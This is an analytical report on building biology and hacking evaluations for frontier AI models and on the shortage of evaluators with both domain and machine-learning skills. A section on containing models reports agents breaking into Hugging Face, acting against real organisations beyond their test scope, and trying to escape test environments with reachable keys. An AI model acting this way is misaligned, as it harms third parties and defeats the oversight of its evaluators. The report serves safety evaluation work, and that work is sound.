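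So few participants completed the central tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 90% statistical power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting the effect if 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group completed those tasks. With the actual completion rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

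In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that uplift studies should be large enough to have 95% power to detect the smallest effect worth worrying about, such as a fivefold uplift, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. By that measure the trial is more reassuring than its power figures suggest, since the upper end of its estimate for a typical task was 2.62. But this result applies only to models from mid-2025 and people with little practice in using them. Marshall and colleagues report that Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, because it could plausibly help people with basic technical training towards a biological weapon.

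The participants' records also show the danger of relying on plausible answers. Models gave good step-by-step help with growing cells but often proposed the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. People with models first requested materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices lack the background to recognise a wrong answer or to know what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a movement that text can only describe. Four in ten of the people with models never uploaded an image to one.

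A trial like this takes a large team with varied expertise. Hong had eleven co-authors, and a ten-member advisory board supplied expertise in biosecurity, virology and national security. Three more people decided who had taken part enough to count in the analysis of regular attenders. Staff judged samples without knowing which group they came from. They also had to lower some of the standards. On the second day they let people move on with a less accurate pipetting result because so few were passing. Later, before anyone knew the results by group, they lowered the standard for virus production to match what staff could achieve with the quantities supplied. Only people who had tried the task at the bench could have known that the original standard was unachievable.

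Few organisations can afford to repeat such a trial for each new model. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* estimates that a question set or agent test costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a well-powered uplift study costs millions. It proposes reading a trial's records for places where a model misled people or helped them out of difficulty, then checking whether any cheaper test predicts them. Developers could run that test on every new model. Whoever reads the records would need to understand both the failed experiments and the conversations with the model.

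### How such tests go wrong

Most of the well-known biology tests had some expert input, so there is little direct evidence about tests that machine-learning staff built alone. The existing tests still have serious faults.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions on many subjects. FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI for science, compared its chemistry and biology answers with published research and concluded that about 29% were wrong or misleading. Scale AI, which helped make the exam, later found an error rate of 18% in its own check, according to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. Even at the lower rate, a model that answered everything correctly would score only about 82%. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question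 and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

Machine-learning staff can catch some wrong answer keys without a specialist. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of Beam, a language model, checked one set of training questions. They had a model try each question several times and suspected the key whenever several attempts agreed on a different answer. This takes little effort and works well for calculation errors. It can't settle the disputed questions in the virology test, where the models also agreed with one another against the key. Models that learned from the same literature may share its mistakes, so a virologist still has to decide.

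A test can also be too easy in a way that a biologist would not notice. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a widely used set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reported that the longest of the four options was correct in 42% of its biology questions, compared with the 25% expected by chance. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reported that when three models were shown only the answer options, all three picked the right answer for 405 of the 1,273 biology questions, or about 32%. Experts had written the questions, but it took people who knew how models exploit patterns to find the flaw.

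Materials that evaluators hand out can also make a task easier. In one task of the novice study, participants received the standard paper on the method, and the researchers suspect that this let them read the paper instead of searching the literature.

High scores on weak tests are little evidence of danger. OpenAI's o1 model scored about 87% on WMDP, where human experts score 60%, according to AI Frontiers. Ho and Berg consider the WMDP questions closer to a science quiz than to real work. They conclude that a low score on most such tests is a good sign, while a high one is ambiguous. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) includes the harsher view that policymakers should not rely on assessments without a sound theory of how a model leads to physical harm.

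### Whether good advisers are enough

A general scientist who knows how to run experiments could perhaps lead this work and get the biology from advisers. Much of the work rests on methods that are the same in any field, such as random assignment, blinding and power calculations. Vaccaro and colleagues, who study how people work with AI, wrote detailed guidance on uplift studies without doing any virology. Outside experts can also supply much of the biology, as they did for the virology test by writing the questions and reviewing one another's work.

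The quality of that help depends heavily on how much of the experts' time a project gets. Humanity's Last Exam had expert reviewers too, but they spent only a few minutes on each question, which wasn't enough to catch the errors. Somebody on the project also has to know which answers to doubt and whom to ask. SecureBio had such a person on staff, a trained virologist who wrote its account of the virology test.

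The laboratory trial had excellent advisers, but their expectations were still wrong. In a separate survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the central tasks. The first prediction was nearly twice the actual rate, and the second was about five times the actual rate. Expert consultation and pilot tests had also made the laboratory work look easier than it was for novices. By contrast, the researchers had expected growing cells to be hard, because people usually learn sterile technique and the look of healthy cells from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group succeeded. Specialists may find it hard to remember what a beginner doesn't know. Nothing suggests that an evaluator with both skills would have forecast better. Hong and colleagues instead propose larger pilot studies or more time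 for participants.

ABC-Bench is a better argument for having both skills in one person, or at least in people who work together every day. An adviser checking only the biology could have approved every task without realising that the programming format would hold the human experts back, and a programmer could have approved that format without knowing that biologists don't work that way. The benchmark's makers knew enough about both fields to require Python experience in advance and to explain afterwards why it hadn't been enough.

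All three projects had biologists in the core team, so they don't show how well a general scientist would do by relying entirely on advisers. Such a scientist could probably produce a sound question set, given enough specialists and enough months to work with them. Relying on advisers looks much weaker for agent tasks, and for the week or two before a release, when evaluators must decide whether a strange answer is a mistake, a refusal or a method they hadn't thought of.

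## The hacking half: building realistic attack tests

Hacking tests are hard to build because the target must resemble what a real attacker would face, though they rarely need a panel of specialists to agree on the right answer. Offensive-security specialists, such as penetration testers, build the targets, estimate how hard each one is, and judge what a model's success means for real organisations.

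### Puzzles with a hidden flag

To write a capture-the-flag challenge, a specialist builds a small program or website with a deliberate weakness and puts the flag, a secret string of characters, where only someone who exploits the weakness can read it. The specialist needs skill to make the weakness realistic and to close off easier routes to the flag that would make the challenge meaningless.

UK AISI's suite has 95 such narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They cover skills such as breaking into websites, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). The tiers are based on human experience, and an expert-level task typically requires more than ten years of it, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

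Specialists also estimate how long each task would take a skilled person. Time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete, depend on these estimates. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have worked through them. Using these times, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the time horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded that trend too.

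The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, but this check doesn't cover errors in the human times. If experts overestimate the time for long tasks more than for short ones, progress will look faster than it is, and long tasks have the fewest timings.

### Finding flaws and turning them into attacks

Vulnerability discovery means finding an unknown flaw in real software, and exploit development means writing a working attack that uses it. A model can be good at the first without being dangerous. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* points out that the faulty code may not run in the version people install, or an attacker's input may never reach it. Someone who has written exploits can tell which flaws an attacker could use.

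Tests of hacking skills are laborious to build because they use real software. *BountyBench* (2025), from Stanford, uses 25 real systems and 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. Its developers wrote and checked code to set up each system, attack it, repair it, and confirm that it still worked afterward.

A complete attack takes more than one exploit. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* sets out a method for scoring the difficulty of a whole operation, which can take an expert weeks or months. It adds four abilities to vulnerability research and exploit development: gathering intelligence, staying hidden, deceiving people, and planning. Specialists score the abilities that each step requires, usually from 0 to 10, and combine them with a formula:

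step score = ln(e^a + e^b + … − (n − 1))

Here a, b and so on are the scores for the separate abilities, and n is the number of abilities. The hardest ability affects the result most. A step that scores 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for staying hidden gets a combined score of 3.2, while a step that scores 3.0 for two abilities gets 3.7. The same formula combines the step scores into a score for the operation, and the evaluator then adds a fifth of the planning score.

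Irregular applied the method to a published ten-step exercise modelled on a Russian espionage group. The hardest step scored 3.4, which a newcomer could manage, but the whole operation scored 5.4, which requires an experienced researcher. The scores still depend on judgement. Irregular gives its staff a written description of each score and has a colleague review the results before it uses a new test.

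### How UK AISI built one range

A cyber range joins many such steps in one simulated network. The Last Ones, UK AISI's best-known range, has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* from April 2026. A newer version of the model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed the institute's second range. By then, UK AISI had said that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the best models, and it began building harder ones.

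The hardest range so far is Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The first job was to design the network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate Windows account systems for its offices, administrators and researchers. Designing such a network takes someone who knows how large companies arrange their networks and how attackers move through them. UK AISI got help from SpecterOps, an American security company that had also designed and built its earlier ranges, according to the institute's testimonial in SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

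The builders then added defences, which need a defender's knowledge more than an attacker's. They required administrators to use a dedicated workstation, signed or encrypted the internal traffic, and installed software that watches each machine for signs of attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Earlier ranges contained a deliberate weak path, but Zero Energy had none. That made it more realistic, but nobody could be sure in advance that a solution existed, so a model might have failed because it was too weak or because the task was impossible.

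The builders then placed the model on a machine connected to the network, with standard hacking tools but no account on the company's systems. Its goal was to recover the scrambled form of the password belonging to the main administrator of the research systems. Choosing such a goal requires knowing what an attacker would want to steal and how to design a test whose result anyone can check.

Running the models was machine-learning work. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's two newest models succeeded in every completed run, 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. If the institute had stopped runs at 50 million tokens, the limit in some of its earlier experiments,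 at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs would have failed. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that staff had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

Somebody also had to work out how the models had succeeded. They had formed hypotheses, run experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. They had also benefited from a fault in the range's router, which let them pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers. Recognising the fault's role takes someone who can follow an attack through the network traffic, and a machine-learning engineer who saw only the success rate would have missed it.

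### What a success means for real attackers

Zero Energy had no security staff watching for intruders. UK AISI had also turned off an important Windows protection that worked badly with the range's virtual machines, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. However, the test may also have understated the models' abilities, since better agent software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved the results. UK AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It nevertheless concluded that the results support OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for hacking ability, a threshold in the company's safety framework.

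The lack of active defenders is probably the most important of these limits. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time on networks that did not respond, and 0% to 55% of the time once AI defenders joined. The experiment does not show how an ordinary company's security staff would fare. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also recommends testing against active defenders.

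Staying hidden may be a weak point for current models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on most kinds of hacking task, but on evading detection it scored 52% and Sol scored 51%. This is somewhat reassuring for defenders, though an attacker who finishes in five hours may not need to hide for long.

Such judgements depend on knowing how real intrusions fail, which a pass rate doesn't show. Even specialists can draw the wrong conclusion. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on single tasks but fail to combine them, and concludes that single-task tests understate the risk. If models fail at combining tasks, however, those tests would seem to overstate it.

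### Why routine tests no longer separate the best models

Tests of hacking ability now quickly become too easy for the best models. *CyberGym* asked models to reproduce 1,507 real flaws in 188 software projects from written descriptions, and the best systems reproduced about 20% at publication. By August 2026 the best systems could solve nearly all of its main level, according to the security company depthfirst's *Introducing dfbench v1* (2026). Models have solved all of UK AISI's basic hacking puzzles since February 2026, and GPT-5.5 solved 99% of the next tier, practitioner tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. On the expert tasks, which no model could solve before April 2025, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4%.

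David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that the company's agents had beaten every public hacking test within four weeks, with extra training and help from human experts. He called the tests "totally saturated" and "useless". Armadin sells AI attack-testing, so he has a commercial reason to call public tests obsolete, but the scores also suggest they are too easy. Easy tests are still useful for purposes such as comparing small models or checking that a new version has not got worse, but they can no longer show how far ahead the best model is.

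Realistic networks have lasted somewhat longer. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) contains eight company-like networks with 156 machines, and 15 real web applications with 110 flaws. The team limited which machines could reach which, so an attacker had to move through the network in stages, and added decoys and defensive software to some networks. GPT-5.5, the best performer, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. The team also gave models hints to find out where they got stuck. More detail about the location and type of the flaws raised the scores to 33.0% and 46.3%, so a good part of the difficulty lay in knowing where to look. These results are from June 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, and newer models would probably score higher.

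Irregular went further and did without simulated companies. FrontierCyber gives models a goal, such as reading a protected file, on real phones, routers, databases and other current software with their normal defences and no planted flaws. Irregular has to maintain racks of devices that it can reset between runs, and its specialists predict how hard each challenge will be before any model attempts it. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

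| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty predictions were not very accurate below the top level. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra solved a larger share of the Hard ones than of the Medium ones. The specialists may have misjudged the challenges, or different things may be hard for models than for people. Irregular expects some error and compares its predictions with the results. It judges a model by its results across the whole set of challenges.

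Far fewer people can run harder tests of this kind than can write a beginner's puzzle. These tests have no planted flaw, so there is no answer key, and a model may get halfway to the goal by a route nobody foresaw. Irregular plants markers to detect some of this progress. On one phone, it installed an app with a distinctive name that a web browser should not be able to discover, so a model that mentions the name while attacking through the browser has probably found a real vulnerability. Experts still review the unusual cases, and they have to understand the phone well enough to follow an attack that no one has made before.

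### The price of unpublished flaws

The material for harder tests can also be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, a company that evaluates models for clients, described one such job to Axios in July 2026 for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. A client asked for a "hard mode" version of a popular hacking test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Hackers call such a flaw a zero-day, because the software's maker has had no days to fix it. Canal said that to build the test responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about zero-days on the exploit market. One can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the prices.

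At those prices, buying ten flaws for a modest test would cost $500,000 to $1 million before anyone ran a model. The flaws would also lose their value quickly, because once the software's maker learns of a flaw and publishes a fix, later models may have been trained on text describing it. Keeping the flaws secret would preserve the test but leave everyone who uses the software exposed.

Canal's figures come from one company and cover one kind of test, and there are cheaper ways to get unpublished flaws. In FrontierCyber, models look for them in current software. GPT-6 Astra found several, including one in a widely used database, and Irregular reports such flaws to the software's makers. Evaluators then pay for equipment and expert time instead of buying flaws, but they still can't reuse a challenge once the flaw it revealed is disclosed.

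AI is also making exploits cheaper to write. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from fixes developers had published but users had not yet received, so these were not zero-days. The same approach failed on Chrome. If exploits keep getting cheaper, however, evaluators may spend less on buying flaws and more on people who can judge what the models find.

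One AI developer's simpler answer for Canal was to let its model use the open internet as an "exploit finder". Two incidents that month showed the danger of giving a model that freedom during a test.

### Keeping the model inside the test

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. The same month, UK AISI's staff discovered that some of the agents they were testing had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found such behaviour in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking exercise, but no evidence that it caused real harm.

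The models in the UK AISI incident had not escaped, since staff had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools as an attacker would. Staff had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Both had been common practice. Some of the instructions were also wrong, and led the model to treat the task as impossible without going beyond its intended scope. The wrong instructions don't fully explain what happened, because models sometimes misbehaved even with correct ones, but they made careful task-writing a matter of safety.

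UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed their design. It resumed most of its work around the start of October. In the incident report, UK AISI also promised to check that each task is solvable by its intended route. A range like Zero Energy has no intended route, so evaluators can't make that check in the ordinary way and have to rely more on containment and monitoring.

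Containing a capable model takes much the same skill as attacking a network. Slater told Axios that Armadin's models try to get out of their test environments using whatever keys they can reach. When UK AISI used models to search its own research systems for weaknesses, one model used less than £150 of tokens to find a five-step route by which an ordinary user could have reached other people's work and data. The institute's engineers could follow the route but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

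Stricter containment can also make a test less realistic. A model without internet access can't download the tools a real attacker would use, and may fail for that reason alone. An evaluator who understands both attacks and elicitation can decide which tools to put inside the range beforehand. Someone who knows only how to secure the network might cut the connection and underestimate what the model could do for an attacker.

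### Whether hacking overlaps more with machine learning than biology does

People with both skills are probably more common in hacking than in biology. Penetration testers already write code, and many automate their own tools, so agent software is more familiar to them than to virologists. Several of the biologists who took ABC-Bench, by contrast, made coding errors. Penetration testers' exercises and software are also largely public, and they learn faster than people who work at a laboratory bench because they get quicker feedback.

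Published work supports much of this. Fourteen people, all from Fudan University in Shanghai, built AgentCyberRange, including its networks, their flaws and the software for running AI agents on them. In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, a single researcher combined four existing sets of hacking tasks with a new one and estimated a doubling time of about five months, close to UK AISI's figure. For a Stanford computer-science project, *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, Ethan Ho built a pilot test that includes a simulated water-treatment plant. It is hard to imagine a student doing the equivalent for virology.

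Security specialists have moved towards AI as well. DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran a competition to build AI systems that find and repair flaws automatically. Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* reports that the finalists' systems found 86% of the planted flaws, up from 37% a year earlier. *SpecterOps & OpenAI launch AI security training course* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes eight hours of practical training on language models for security staff. The training includes tricking AI systems into ignoring their instructions, which is useful background for an evaluator but teaches little about measuring what a model can do.

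Elicitation is still a separate skill. When the consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, only Claude Mythos finished (Constantin 2026, *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*). Cheap agent software then closed the gap, so the ranking had partly measured the tools around the models. UK AISI doesn't seem to expect one person to have both skills. In its advert for a *Cyber Security researcher*, it asks for a hacking background and has the recruit advise machine-learning scientists on interpreting results.

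This evidence doesn't show how many people have both skills, but it suggests that the overlap is largest among people who can write puzzles and run agents on them. Current models have already solved most of those puzzles. For Zero Energy, UK AISI needed an outside attack-simulation company, a national security authority and five months. Few computer-science students could have replaced either partner, and coding skill would not have made the work much quicker.

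## How many people have both skills, and what the hiring evidence shows

Nobody seems to have counted the people who could both design a test of hacking or weapons-relevant biology and properly elicit a model's abilities on it. Employers' complaints and job adverts give some indirect evidence. Requiring both skills can leave few candidates.

### The arithmetic of needing two skills

An employer who insists on both skills recruits from a pool of this size:

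N × p(first skill) × p(second skill, given the first) × p(willing and eligible)

N is the number of people the employer could in principle consider. Each p is the share of the remaining people who meet the next requirement. The last p is the share who would take the job and whom the employer could lawfully hire. For some posts, the employer can lawfully hire only people who can get a security clearance.

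Suppose, purely for illustration, that a country has a million people with training in science or engineering, of whom 0.5% know enough virology to design a good test and 1% can run rigorous elicitation. If the two skills are independent, 1% of the 5,000 people who know enough virology can also run rigorous elicitation, which is 50 people. If a tenth of those are willing and eligible, an employer can hire five.

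The result depends heavily on whether the skills tend to go together. They might if both come from the same habit, such as writing code to automate one's own work. But people with one skill might also be less likely to have the other, because each takes years to learn and a virologist who spends those years in the lab has little time left for language models. In the table, only the share of virologists who can run elicitation changes.

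| Relation between the skills | Virologists who can run elicitation | People with both skills | Willing and eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| They exclude each other | 0.2% | 10 | 1 |
| They are unrelated | 1% | 50 | 5 |
| They go together | 5% | 250 | 25 |

The two skills probably go together in hacking. In virology they are more likely to be unrelated, or rarely found in the same person. Even if every virologist could run elicitation, the employer would have only 500 candidates, because the number of people with both skills can't exceed the number with the rarer one.

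An employer can avoid most of this shortage by hiring two specialists in place of one person with both skills. At the same one-in-ten rate, 500 virologists and 1,000 elicitation specialists would take the job, enough for 500 pairs. That is a hundred times the five people who have both skills, so whether a pair can do the work matters more than the exact percentages.

Errors in the percentages also multiply. If each of the three shares could be three times too high or too low, the true answer could be anything from zero to 135. Part of the uncertainty comes from the word "elicitation", which an employer might use to mean either running a question set in Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, or fine-tuning a model. Far more virologists could learn to do the first than could do the second.

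Employers can also misjudge the overlap by looking at their own staff. In the example with unrelated skills, 14,950 people have at least one of the two, and only about one in 300 of them has both. A laboratory that hired from this group would have very few staff with both skills. It might conclude that people who know biology are less likely to know machine learning, although the two skills are unrelated in the wider population.

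The share willing to work as evaluators is probably the hardest to guess, since people with both skills have the widest choice of other work. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* draws on interviews with senior people in AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems. According to the paper, experienced people want at least two years of secure funding, a role that will impress later employers, and reasonable pay, but the organisations that need them regularly fail to offer these. Better terms would increase the number of people available, even without new training.

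A small pool of qualified people is a shortage only when employers want to hire more people than it holds. If twenty organisations each wanted two virology evaluators with both skills, and only 25 such people were willing to take the jobs, 15 of the 40 posts would stay empty. One organisation could fill its posts by hiring from another, but the total number of empty posts would not change.

### Is the scarcity measured or assumed?

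Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that the shortage of evaluators is structural, a result of models outgrowing their tests. A benchmark, a fixed test for comparing models, is informative only on questions that some of the best models get right and others get wrong. As models improve, the useful questions are those near the limit of what models can do. Few people can write them, so hiring more ordinary question-writers doesn't help.

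Their model treats a benchmark score s as a noisy signal of a model's true quality q:

s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here ξ is systematic bias, for example from questions that leaked into training data, ε is random error, and B is the benchmark's validity. If validity falls by half, the variance from random error quadruples. Each question adds to B in proportion to φ(θ − c)(1 − z), where θ is the question's difficulty and c is the ability of the best models. The function φ peaks when θ equals c, so a question that every model solves, or that none can, adds little. The question's exposure, z, is a number between 0 and 1 for how far models have already seen it or developers have trained for it.

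To keep a benchmark useful, someone must keep writing questions whose difficulty matches the best models. Esposito and Zhang assume that harder questions cost more, and that the cost rises faster as difficulty increases. They call this the "key scarcity assumption", and their conclusion that replacing worn-out questions becomes ever more expensive follows almost directly from it.

Esposito and Zhang also have measured evidence from micro1, a platform where professionals do paid evaluation work, covering more than 1,000 people with professional credentials. They find a scarcity premium for work that takes a lot of judgement and is hard to reduce to rules. This is some evidence that buyers compete for people who can do it. But doctors and senior engineers are expensive to hire for nearly anything because they can earn well elsewhere, and we can't tell from one platform whether the premium reflects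 that or a shortage of good evaluators.

The argument also covers only one kind of skill, because its model describes an evaluator by a single number, the quality of their input. This leaves out a virologist who writes superb questions but can't tell whether an AI system refused to answer or lacked the knowledge to. If Esposito and Zhang are right that expert question-writers are scarce, evaluators with both skills would be scarcer still, but their evidence doesn't show by how much.

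The history of hacking tests makes the assumption about cost plausible. Zero Energy took five months to build, and the newest models solved it in every completed run. However, a test's difficulty doesn't always come from its writer's skill. FrontierCyber's challenges are hard mainly because their targets are real devices and software.

The cost of hard questions could also fall if AI learned to write them, but the model holds the cost curve fixed. In the one trial that bears on this, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. AI models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Developers have improved AI models fastest on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics, and judging whether a test is good is not such a task. But METR wanted evaluations its own researchers could use, so the result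 may not apply to virology questions, for which experts can at least agree on an answer.

Esposito and Zhang also argue that companies invest less in good benchmarks than would be best for everyone, because regulators, customers and rival developers share the benefit of knowing how good the models are. If so, some of the apparent shortage of evaluators would be a shortage of money to employ them, though METR's experience suggests otherwise.

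### Employers who cannot hire enough people

Beth Barnes, who founded METR after leaving OpenAI in 2022, told Business Insider that METR can already raise the money it needs but that a shortage of people limits its growth. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese article on the interview, reports that METR has 35 staff and that Barnes would ideally make the team many times larger. Salaries of up to $503,000 had not solved the shortage. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage limits how many questions the team can study, and would be happy to see the whole field grow tenfold.

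Barnes is in a good position to know, and heads of non-profits seldom volunteer that they have enough money. Her statement and Parikh's are good evidence that evaluators with strong machine-learning skills are hard to hire, but neither was talking about biologists or hackers. Parikh's example was research on how models reason internally, which takes machine-learning skill. The difficulty also depends on METR's own standards, since an organisation willing to hire less qualified people could find them.

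Chris Painter, METR's president, thought that more staff from AI companies might join if governments set up a clear system of regulation, even though METR can't offer them equity. He expected that the field could then grow very quickly. If he is right, many people who could fill the gap already exist, and the small number in the formula is the share of them who are willing. An August article in Fortune (2026) similarly argued that independent verification is not held back by a lack of technical talent, and that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models.

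Several American lawmakers want independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check whether AI companies keep their safety promises and how dangerous their models are. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports a wider shortage, with "simply not enough people with the right skills" to staff a strong version of this system. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of those skills, told her that very few people can answer both the technical questions and the related ones about how companies govern themselves. Nat Purser, of the audit-standards non-profit AVERI, called the challenge serious but probably not "insurmountable".

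Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires audits of AI developers against their own commitments. In an accountants' trade publication, Bramwell (2026) objected that the law "describes a profession that does not exist" (*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*). Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the team that built the model, because it can't audit a role it has no expert in (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

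Chiodo's rule calls for many specialists, but none of them has to combine two fields. Most of the work Irwin describes, such as reading a company's safety policy and checking whether its staff followed it, doesn't require combining two fields either. These accounts therefore show a general shortage of people who can inspect AI companies, but not how many of the missing people would need to know both machine learning and virology.

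Even a demanding law might require few people with both skills. A bill before the Massachusetts legislature in November 2026 would require a yearly audit of each company's compliance and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk about every four months. If it covered five developers, they would need 15 risk evaluations a year. A team that spent six weeks on each could do eight or nine a year, so two teams would be enough, with perhaps a handful of people in each dangerous field who also know machine learning. The compliance audits would probably need many more people, but with different skills.

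A general shortage of evaluators and a shortage of evaluators with both skills could differ in size and need different remedies. Moving engineers from AI companies to independent bodies would ease the general shortage. It would help much less with biology tests, because few of those engineers have experience troubleshooting virus cultures.

### Job adverts as evidence

Most job adverts from the main employers don't require both skills, which suggests that these employers either don't need recruits with both or don't expect to find them.

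Applications for UK AISI's *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio* job closed on 6 September 2026. The institute wanted a doctorate in virology, microbiology or a related subject, or equivalent experience. Applicants had to be "fluent enough in frontier AI" to discuss model evaluations and experimental design seriously, but did not need to be machine-learning researchers. Coding and laboratory experience were optional. The recruit would design tests and rubrics, and judge whether a model's answer was scientifically meaningful or only sounded plausible. The listed selection process included a take-home exercise on the candidate's own subject and an interview with one of the institute's specialists, but no separate test of machine-learning skill.

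The institute can ask for so little machine-learning knowledge because others on the team have it. The advert lists machine-learning researchers and engineers, software engineers, virologists, bacteriologists, behavioural scientists, biosecurity experts and policy specialists. Its cybersecurity advert follows the same pattern.

The American centre, CAISI, took a similar approach when it recruited a cyber specialist under its former name. It required a year of specialised experience in offensive work, such as analysing vulnerabilities, writing exploits or reverse engineering, and a degree in computer science or enough courses in mathematics, statistics and computing. It asked for no experience with machine learning, although the duties included connecting new AI research with established methods of attack. A recruit with only the required experience would have had to learn the AI side on the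 job. CAISI also required a current top-secret clearance, so it treated clearance as harder to supply after hiring than knowledge of AI.

That notice also states that NIST, the centre's parent agency, has a "severe shortage of candidates" for the occupation. Nearly the same sentence appears in NIST's *Synthetic Biology Scientist*, a May 2026 notice for a post measuring engineered proteins and automating laboratory work. Both posts used direct-hire authority, which lets an agency appoint qualified people without rating and ranking the applicants or giving preference to veterans. A severe shortage is one of the legal grounds for using this procedure, which explains why the sentence appears in unrelated notices. At most, it is evidence that NIST struggles to fill technical posts in general, not that evaluators in particular are scarce.

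The most direct statement comes from a January job advertisement for an AI security researcher at the Software Engineering Institute (2026), a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The advertisement listed both kinds of knowledge, from common machine-learning software to tools for reverse engineering. The institute encouraged people with a solid background in AI or cybersecurity, "but not both", to apply if they were eager to learn quickly. It wanted people "willing to cross-train" and accepted a bachelor's degree with three years of experience. The job was to find weaknesses in AI systems and defend those systems. This differs from measuring how well a model can hack, but it draws on the same two fields.

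METR looked first for machine-learning skills. Its job advert, online in May 2024, listed cybersecurity and knowledge of online crime as bonus skills that would help it assess what models can do in those areas. Models have since become strong hackers, and METR may well ask for more security expertise now.

All of these employers apparently expected to hire people with one skill and at most a working knowledge of the other. They may have tried and failed to find people with both, or they may not have needed them because their teams already covered both fields. Some may also have left a skill off the required list to avoid putting off good applicants. The adverts fit any of these explanations. They also don't include the figures that would show a shortage, such as how many people applied, how many were suitable, and how long the post stayed open.

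"Both skills" is too crude a description of what employers want. UK AISI asked for mastery of one field and fluency in the other, and fluency is far more common than mastery. If 20% of the illustrative country's 5,000 virologists were fluent enough in AI, that would give 1,000 people, of whom 100 would be willing and eligible, compared with the five who could run rigorous elicitation themselves.

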